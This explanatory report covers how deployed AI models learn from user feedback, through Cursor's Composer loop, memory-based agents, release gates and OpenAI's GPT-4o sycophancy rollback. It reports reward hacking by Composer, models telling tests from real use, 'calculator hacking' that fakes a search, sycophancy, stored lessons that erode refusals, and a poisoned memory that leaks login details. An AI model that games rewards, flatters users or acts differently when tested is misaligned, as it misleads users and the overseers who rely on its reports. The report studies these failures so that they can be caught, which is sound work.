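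Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, a rate ZenML considers plausible. The new model would make 79. If the 28% increase is relative, programmers would accept about 38% of those, which is again 30, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. On these assumptions, programmers got as much help as before with fewer interruptions. But ZenML points out that withholding the least promising suggestions raises the accept rate even if no suggestion gets better, and that some of the gain could have come from a better base model or more data.

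RLinf reproduced the loop with an AI judge in place of programmers. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on test problems, scoring higher than a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. The judge's scores were used both as the training reward and as the test results, so this shows that the method can raise its own reward, but not that programmers would accept more suggestions.

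### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that most of its training takes place in simulated sessions with the same tools as the real product. These sessions can closely imitate a programmer's computer, but it is much harder to simulate how the programmer behaves. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described an additional training stage that uses real sessions.

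A cycle begins when Cursor releases a checkpoint. Software in the editor records how users respond to it. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust every weight in the model. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the model has not become significantly worse, Cursor releases it and starts again.

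Each update cycle for Cursor's Composer model takes about five hours, which is short enough for all or nearly all of the data to come from the version being trained. The cycle also depends on users reacting quickly, and Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will be judging a finished result.

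Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no underlying rates or margins of error. The first two measures may also be close to what the model was already rewarded for. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has examined it.

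### Two ways to avoid a low reward

On hard tasks, Composer learned to issue broken tool calls, which are faulty requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding the training examples that contained them.

Discarding broken calls from the training data can still teach a model to make them. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at some hard type of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, so other actions become more likely. Discarding broken calls has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0, so training never pushes them down. Tab learned to stay silent by the same arithmetic, but Cursor wanted Composer to make a genuine attempt.

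Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company first noticed it.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower it, while a clarifying question contained no code to penalise. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. This was partly desirable, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer could keep gaining reward by asking more questions, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's engineers discovered this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, but they have not published the new formula.

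Simulated training also produced bad habits. Composer 2 began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and using the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. When Cursor sees such behaviour, it adds extra rewards to discourage it.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but is also more likely to be noticed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live training, users trying to get work done will object. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model.

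Neither of Composer's hacks met that demanding condition. Users who received a broken command or an unnecessary question were no closer to finishing their work, but the reward didn't penalise the model for this. Engineers found the excess questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour. If they had looked only at the reward, they would have seen no problem.

Developers can also catch cheating without users. In some of Composer 2.5's simulated training, Cursor removed features from a piece of software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how a deleted function had been declared. Another time, it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of an outside library. Cursor's monitoring tools detected both cases.

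Real users make cheating harder to hide only when they notice the fault and the reward records their reaction. A programmer will notice a broken command immediately, but a missing permission check can go unnoticed for months. If the programmer keeps the code without the check, it counts as a success under Cursor's measure of whether users keep edits.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when users cannot see the outcome. A small model handled requests from simulated customers, who could not check the company's database to see whether a booking had really changed. A second model selected conversations for training based on the customers' reactions. It interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected were failures. After 30 days, the score of the larger of the two models tested had fallen from 23% to 4% on the full set of test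 tasks, averaged over three runs.

### Learning from what users write

A reward for a whole task contains little information about which step went wrong. If Composer calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted short hints at the point of error, such as a list of available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, at that step only.

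Users often give feedback in their follow-up messages. In more than a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of user messages retried a request and included some feedback. After the fifth turn, the figure was 83%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method that rewrites answers to take account of this feedback and trains the model to prefer each rewrite to the original. The model also receives a summary of what that user has wanted in the past.

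Many users never write a follow-up. For each of their requests, a second version of RLHI generates 64 answers, uses a reward model to pick the best and worst for that user, and trains the model on the difference between the two.

An AI judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The starting model, with 8 billion weights, won 32.5% of the comparisons. After training on rewrites, and with the summaries in use, it won 54.9%. Ten human judges preferred the trained models to the starting model a little under three-quarters of the time. Most of the improvement depended on a filter that removed poor conversations and any rewrite that scored below the original. Without the filter, the gain was only 2.5 points. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

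The researchers used stored conversations rather than a live loop, which they expect would bring larger gains. Before training, they replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from their own model, so the users' follow-ups were reactions to answers the model had not written. Data from a live loop would not have that flaw, but the model would be changing the conversations it learned from.

### Limiting where a lesson applies

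A programmer at the clinic might tell the assistant to drop the permission check from a page that shows only opening hours. That is sensible for this page, but it could be dangerous if the model learned to drop permission checks in general. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to keep a model from applying such lessons too broadly.

The SLIFT method splits a user's message into separate points and classifies each one. A point is a "Fix" if every correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, such as the correction of a factual error. It is a "Spec" if it states a preference between answers that would all have been acceptable, such as a request for a cooking analogy. Anything unclear or unrelated is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. Only Fix points support a change to the model's default behaviour. In a sample of real conversations,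 one model classified 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The first adapter learns only from Fixes and changes the default answer. The second learns from Specs. It takes each request and the default answer as input, and either keeps the answer or proposes a change.

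On a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised an 8-billion-weight model's score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the best competing training method reached 49.6. In tests on a 14-billion-weight model, putting both kinds of lesson into one adapter lowered performance by about two points. Training the second adapter only on cases that needed a change cut an instruction-following score from 69.7% to 57.6%, because the adapter had no examples of when to leave an answer unchanged.

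Feedback from real users was less helpful than feedback from simulated ones. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks with simulated users but on only 50% with real users. Training on the real feedback raised the larger model's win rate on new user requests by about one point. The benchmarks measure the quality of answers, so they don't show whether a lesson about an opening-hours page would also affect how the model handles patients' records.

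### When nightly learning makes a model worse

Most studies of learning from feedback cover one or a few rounds of training. Kongsilp followed small models through up to 365 nightly rounds. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop. A judge chose which attempts it should learn from, training updated an adapter overnight, and the model took regular tests on 50 other purchases. It scored about 13 out of 100 before training.

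| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own record of success | About 63 | 61 after a year, in one run |
| The model, after reading the user's reaction | 15 on average | 5 on average after a year |
| A separate model that often mistook politeness for approval | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0–3 in three | Not tested |
| A separate model that waited for a clear verdict | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9–22 in the four runs on day 60, 0 in the other |

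The early collapses came from very few lessons. In one case, a simulated shopper thanked the model warmly for trying but bought nothing. A separate model that scored shoppers' reactions gave this one the top score, so the failed attempt became a lesson. Of the 20 runs that used a separate model this way, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and in that run the model never found anything to learn from.

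Across 97 runs, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the score on day 14. Part of this correlation is circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first-night comparison is better evidence because all the runs started from about the same level.

Keeping failures out of the lessons did not guarantee lasting improvement. In the four runs whose gains faded between day 14 and day 60, only 2–10% of the lessons were failures. But those runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 when lessons were selected using the shop's record. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

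The models were tiny and all the users were simulated. The models learned almost only to complete purchases, and the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. The runs that used the shop's record also differed from the others by leaving out second attempts after a failure. The study is a warning about unattended learning, but Cursor's model is much larger, is updated on billions of tokens at a time and is tested before each release, so it may behave quite differently.

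### Forgetting

Learning one task can make a model worse at another because the same weights contribute to many skills, and an update is calculated only from new examples unless the developer includes earlier ones.

Training on correct lessons can also weaken skills a model doesn't practise. In the customer-service experiment, Kongsilp also trained models only on conversations that had truly succeeded. Nearly three-quarters of the larger model's training conversations concerned airline bookings, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three runs and no untrained comparison group, and differences under about 10 points could be chance. The telephone score fell by 22 points, however, and it fell in all six runs that used true outcomes.

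Developers can mix old examples into each round of training, though this protects only the skills those examples cover. They can also limit how much training changes the model. Cursor's training for Composer 2 penalises large changes to the model's output probabilities, while RLinf used no such penalty and kept its updates small instead. SLIFT trains its first adapter to stay close to the original model's behaviour except where a Fix calls for a change.

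None of these measures can fix a learning loop that keeps training the model on bad lessons. Kongsilp tested four adapter designs, some of them meant to protect earlier learning, on models that judged their own work. All four scored about 50 on day 7 but had dropped to between 26 and 38 a week later.

### Why one lesson is hard to remove

A developer cannot undo a bad lesson just by subtracting the change it made, because that change also affected how far later lessons moved the weights. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each lesson moves it halfway to a target value. Lesson A has a target of 8, so the weight moves to 4. Lesson B has a target of 10, so the weight moves from 4 to 7. Subtracting A's change of 4 leaves 3, but without lesson A, lesson B would have moved the weight from 0 to 5.

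The subtraction fails because B's effect depended on the weight's value after A. A real update changes billions of weights using many examples at once, and thousands more updates may follow. To remove a lesson correctly, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before it and repeat all the later training without it.

In a live loop, deleting the original rejections does not fully undo their effect, because the later data they influenced remains. Once the clinic's assistant began leaving out the permission check, programmers saw different suggestions, and their reactions became the next round's data. The developer could instead train the assistant to include the check again, but this adds new training on top of the old and may disturb other behaviour.

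An adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so detaching it restores the original model exactly. But this also removes all the improvements the adapter made.

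## Updating an agent's memory while its weights stay fixed

Unlike an adapter, persistent memory keeps each lesson as a separate piece of text, so a person can delete one lesson and keep the rest.

### From a finished task to a stored lesson

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the whole process for an agent that serves bank customers. The agent uses Spark, a shared memory service made by the researchers' own company.

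The agent talks to a customer, searches the bank's policy documents and changes the bank's records. When the conversation ends, feedback arrives as either a verdict, which shows only whether the task succeeded, or a correction, which lists the right actions after a failure. The software gives the model the conversation and the feedback, and prompts it to write a lesson. Spark stores the lesson with a title and a question that a future agent might ask. When a customer later brings a similar problem, the agent searches the memory, and any matching lesson enters its context.

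The agent can't save lessons in the middle of a conversation, because it might save a mistake it is confident about. If it fails and is told only that it failed, it can record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because it still doesn't know the right answer.

Each lesson follows the pattern "WHEN this situation arises, THEN take this action". A good lesson for an online shop's agent might be "WHEN a customer reports a damaged item and the order is less than 30 days old, THEN offer a refund." The agent can check both conditions before acting. The lesson "Customers give high ratings when they get refunds" is too broad. It may be true, but it sets no limit on when to give a refund, so an agent that follows it may refund people who have no claim to one.

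### Learning from verdicts and from corrections

Tablan and colleagues tested the method on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. They used Mistral Large, whose weights are public, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. With or without a memory, the agents could search about 700 policy documents. The memory began empty, and the agents attempted every task once in each of four rounds.

| Model | Feedback used for lessons | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt |
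|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Corrections helped Mistral solve many more tasks, but it often failed those tasks again on the next attempt. With verdicts alone, it learned less but kept more of what it learned. Even without a memory, Mistral repeated 61% of its successes, because most of them came from a few tasks that were easy for it.

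With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Claude went from 26 to 48. The lessons helped when the same problem came back, but there is no sign that they helped with different problems. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks, yet both models did about as well in that round as they had without a memory. The researchers think the lessons didn't carry over because the tasks had little in common.

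The lessons also helped models that had not written them. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it could read Claude's lessons, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's lessons. A company that replaces its agent's model may therefore carry old lessons, good and bad, into the new system.

These results come from a single run of each condition, with feedback that was always correct, whereas feedback from real customers is sometimes late, missing or mistaken. The learning also did not show up in the benchmark's strictest measure, which counts a task only if the agent solves it on all four attempts. A task that the agent fails once and then learns to solve does not count, and Mistral scored 3.1% on this measure with or without a memory.

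### One attempt and one piece of feedback

Most users don't bring the same task back four times, so Tan and colleagues gave their agents one live attempt at each task, followed by one score and one comment from a simulated user. The agents worked through 1,800 AI research tasks or 2,000 office tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet from a company's files. Many tasks shared materials or called for similar skills, so experience with one could help with another.

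The researchers compared two ways of learning through memory. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases as examples, while EvoSkill turns feedback into written instructions called skills. They also tested two methods that update the weights. REINFORCE++ trains on the live attempts. Their own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, adds seven practice attempts per task and has the original model score them. The table shows results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, on a scale of 0 to 100.

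| Method | What it changes | Live research tasks, compared with no learning | Live office tasks, compared with no learning | New research tasks afterwards | New office tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | Memory | −1.1 | −6.5 | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | Memory | +2.5 | +0.9 | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | +5.6 | −0.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
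| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights | +10.7 | +4.5 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Weight updates had a clear advantage on research tasks. On office tasks, CASCADE did slightly better than REINFORCE++, and live work was worse with EvoSkill's instructions than with no learning.

Tan and colleagues looked into why stored lessons failed to help. In one case, the agent had to check the statistics in a research paper. CASCADE retrieved an earlier success with the same paper, but that task had been to match the paper's methods to its code, so it helped little with the arithmetic. In another case, EvoSkill had written instructions for recovering from a particular network error, but the agent opened them in only two of the 33 later tasks where they were available.

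Small models may hardly use their stored lessons. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights, opened its stored skills less than 1% of the time, even when a stronger model, GLM-5.2, had written them, and having skills changed its score by no more than about a point. GLM-5.2 opened the skills it had written 80% of the time, and its score rose from 81.1 to 87.5. Even when both models received identical guidance for the same task, GLM-5.2 met all 11 of the user's criteria and Qwen met two. So an operator who finds a sensible rule in an agent's memory can't assume the agent follows it.

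### When a record of failure invites repetition

Agents also learn within a task. If a tool call fails, the software normally leaves the call and its error message in the transcript so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that this makes small models more likely to repeat it.

The study covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. For each test case, Gumaan calculated how likely a model was to write a particular faulty call, first with no record of the call and then with a transcript showing that it had failed. Among four possible calls, including the correct one, the average probability of the faulty call rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none when the transcript had no record of it.

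The models were mostly copying the failed call, since 83% of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not reduce the effect, but replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of it.

Deleting the failed attempt altogether led to more repeated failures. Gumaan had one of the models, with half a billion weights, carry out 24 tasks on its own. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. With failed attempts deleted, the figure was 80%, because the model received the same context as before and produced the same action. Descriptions of the failures brought it down to 16%, though with so few tasks that drop could be chance. They didn't help the model complete more tasks.

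Gumaan studied the effect of a transcript within one task and did not test notes that an agent retrieves days later. The study also does not show that large models behave this way. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and no model tested was close in size to a leading commercial model.

It does give developers a reason to be careful about how they word warnings in long-term memory. In the banking experiment, when the only feedback on a failure was a verdict, the lesson had to quote the failed action word for word, the form that caused trouble here. Mistral Large, a far larger model, still improved when it learned from verdicts. But its memory also contained lessons from successes, and Tablan and colleagues did not measure the effect of the warnings separately.

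### Lessons from success can weaken refusals

A lesson that improves an agent's work can also make the agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies that had helped. The weights of its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

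The same researchers simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that shortly before, the agent had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request and had received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. One incident was enough to change its behaviour, so an operator who checks an agent once a quarter could miss the change for months.

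Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether lessons from harmless tasks alone could cause this kind of decline. They gave such lessons to agents built on seven models, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for every model in all three tests. In a web-browsing test, it rose from 37% to 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When agents kept collecting lessons as they worked, none returned to its original level of safety.

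A longer context can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, close to its original rate, so the content of the lessons had caused the change. Nearly all the lessons described how to get something done, and almost none described when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents even less safe.

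How a system selects its memories can add to the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, argues that a memory will gradually lose its safety rules if it keeps only what improves task performance. A note about refusing dangerous requests rarely helps an agent finish a task, so this kind of selection tends to remove it.

The remedies tested so far have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals limited the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. The models in both studies are about a year old or older. Newer ones may resist the decline better, but a developer can't establish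 that by testing a model with an empty memory.

### Each customer's copy can drift separately

Suppose a developer sells the same coding assistant to 500 clinics. In Tan and colleagues' notation, every clinic's agent has the same weights, θ, but its own memory, M. One agent might learn to leave out the permission check on pages that show only opening hours, while another might learn to omit it on any page meant for staff, including those with patients' records. The developer tested θ with an empty memory or one it had prepared, so its tests don't cover either agent as it now works. The developer may not even have the right to read the agents' memories.

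*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of change by separating how well a model performs, how much the stored notes help, and whether the agent behaves the same after a change of model. Since an agent's answers vary from run to run, a difference counts as drift only if it is larger than that variation. A clinic could apply the same standard to its own agent by running a few sensitive tasks several times with the memory and several times without it.

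*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how personal preferences in an agent's memory can alter the settings it chooses for unrelated professional work. For example, an agent might search fewer records because its user likes short answers. The researchers refined their test cases until the effect was easy to measure, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

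It may also be unclear who wrote a lesson. A programmer at the clinic complains, the agent turns the complaint into a rule, and an administrator may or may not approve it. Spark can also merge similar lessons and derive new ones that no agent contributed. In the banking experiment, no person reviewed any of this. The developer designed the process, but the clinic and its staff supplied much of the content, which matters for blame whether or not the law treats the clinic as the system's provider.

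### Reading, dating and deleting lessons

Written lessons are much easier to oversee. An administrator can read the rule about permission checks, see when it appeared and which conversation it came from, and delete it before the next session. Nobody can do that with a change spread across billions of weights. Emptying the memory also restores the agent the developer supplied, if nothing else has changed.

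These benefits depend on good records. Each lesson needs a date, its author, the task and feedback behind it, and links to any earlier lessons it draws on. Without those links, an administrator might delete a bad lesson but leave another that the software derived from it.

An investigator cannot tell how much a memory influences an agent just by reading it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that retrieves five memories before paying for a flight. One that looks routine contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's login details there. Another looks suspicious but is harmless. To find the cause reliably, an investigator has to rerun the task five times, neutralising a different memory each time. These reruns take too long to do while a user is waiting, so Pan and colleagues trained a model to predict their results.

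Correcting the original mistake may not be enough if the agent has already learned from it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's standing instructions from cautious to decisive and let it build up memories under the new ones. An AI judge scored how decisive its answers were on five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 for the original agent and 7.0 after the change. Tallam then restored the cautious instructions but kept the memories, and the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

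(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This was a small experiment with one model, but it shows why an operator who reverses a bad instruction should also check the lessons the agent wrote while following it. Clearing the memory as well would have returned Tallam's agent to its starting state, but it would also have erased any useful lessons.

Someone also has to read the lessons. If an agent writes one lesson per conversation and handles 400 conversations a day, a reviewer who spends a minute on each lesson needs more than six and a half hours a day. A clinic without that much time could first review lessons that remove a check or widen a permission, and hold each one back until a person approves it.

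## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

Nobody can read a weight update the way they can read a stored lesson, so the developer has to find out what it does by trying it, first in private and then on a growing number of users. The developer can stop the update at each stage.

### The gates in order

| Gate | What the developer does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
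| Offline tests | Scores the new version's answers to a fixed set of prompts | Lost skills and known faults | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert trial | Has experienced staff use the new version freely | An odd tone, or a fault that no test measures | Rare faults, and problems that build up over weeks |
| Safety tests | Tries to get dangerous help from it, and asks it high-stakes questions | Serious harms the developer already knows about | Harm that arises in ordinary, friendly use |
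| Small live comparison | Gives it to a few users and compares them with the rest | Common changes in how real people respond | Rare or delayed harm, and faults that users like |
| Staged release | Raises the share of users in steps | Faults that appear only with more users, before everyone has the update | Harm that takes longer to appear than the steps last |
| Monitoring | Tracks complaints and checks samples of conversations | New faults and gradual changes | Anything the monitors don't look for and users don't report |
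| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Nothing new, but it stops further harm from the update | Harm already done, and faults the earlier version shares |

The first four gates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates. The easiest gates to run usually come first. An offline test exposes no users to the new version, so a developer can run one on every candidate, as Cursor does in its five-hour cycle.

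One weakness of offline tests is that models can often recognise them, and may then behave differently than they do with users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

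### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make offline tests more like real use. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The developer can use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and later check the forecast against the real rate.

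The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. For prohibited content alone, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

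The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the test set-up and the live system, and engineers can probably reduce these differences.

Agents are harder to test because they act on outside systems. If an untested agent can edit real files, the test may cause the harm it was meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real session with an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database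 of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

The developer of the clinic's assistant could use this method to replay last month's half-written code and count how often a new checkpoint leaves out the permission check. But the developer would find this omission only if someone thought to count it or noticed it while auditing the replies.

A good forecast can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this, but a developer still can't assume that a version will keep behaving as it did in its first week.

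### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had already released several updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards.

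Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

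OpenAI said that some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", with some more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during this testing. Employees told the Times that the warning was clearer. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

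OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI chose to launch a popular update with good test results rather than hold it back because of its testers' impressions.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it to all users |
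| Saturday 26 April | Monitored early use and feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its full account |

A bigger live test probably wouldn't have helped. The flattery was common and the people in the test liked it, so adding more people would only have made OpenAI more certain that the update was popular. The company later acknowledged that its live tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

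The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was launching the update on the strength of test scores and live results despite the testers' doubts. That is a fair reading, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they often did, giving them a veto would block many good updates. The testers' doubts were specific enough to suggest what to measure, so a less disruptive response would have been to delay the launch for a few days and have people score several hundred of the new model's answers for flattery.

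### What the rollback restored

OpenAI used two remedies because they worked at different speeds. It could change the system prompt in one night, but a prompt affects behaviour less than training does. Restoring the earlier weights was more thorough but took a day, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March and was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The Times doesn't trace the crises or the lawsuits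 to a single version.

To be able to roll back an update, a developer needs to save the system prompt, operating rules and any persistent memory along with the weights. Restoring only one of these may not be enough, as Tallam's experiment with restored instructions showed. The developer also has to decide what to do with feedback collected while the faulty version was live. If OpenAI had trained its next model on the thumbs-up ratings that HH received, the flattery could have returned.

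### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could choose to try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy, and reported the results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). The average score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning which replies score well.

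OpenAI later broadened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance created for an update in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was also testing models in long simulated conversations about mental health, where a problem may emerge only after many messages, and that it had tried the replay method before a release. Users can now choose among several personalities, as OpenAI had promised in its first, shorter explanation.

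There is less evidence that behaviour problems now block launches. The GPT-5.4 document describes the replay results, which include rates of deception, mainly as a check for things getting worse. If the results had got substantially worse in the most important categories, OpenAI would "investigate further" and be more cautious in its assessment, which is a weaker commitment than it made in 2025. None of these documents shows whether the company introduced the alpha phase or has ever held back an update because of testers' doubts.

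The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### How many trials it takes to find a rare harm

OpenAI missed the flattery because it wasn't measuring it. Even a developer that measures the right thing can miss a rare harm.

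Suppose a developer checks 30,000 answers and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of this happening would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

Suppose a developer tests an update on 30,000 answers and finds no harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, finding no cases in *n* trials puts the 95% upper limit at 3/*n*. Even with a rate below 1 in 10,000, a service that gives a million answers a day could still produce nearly 100 harmful ones a day.

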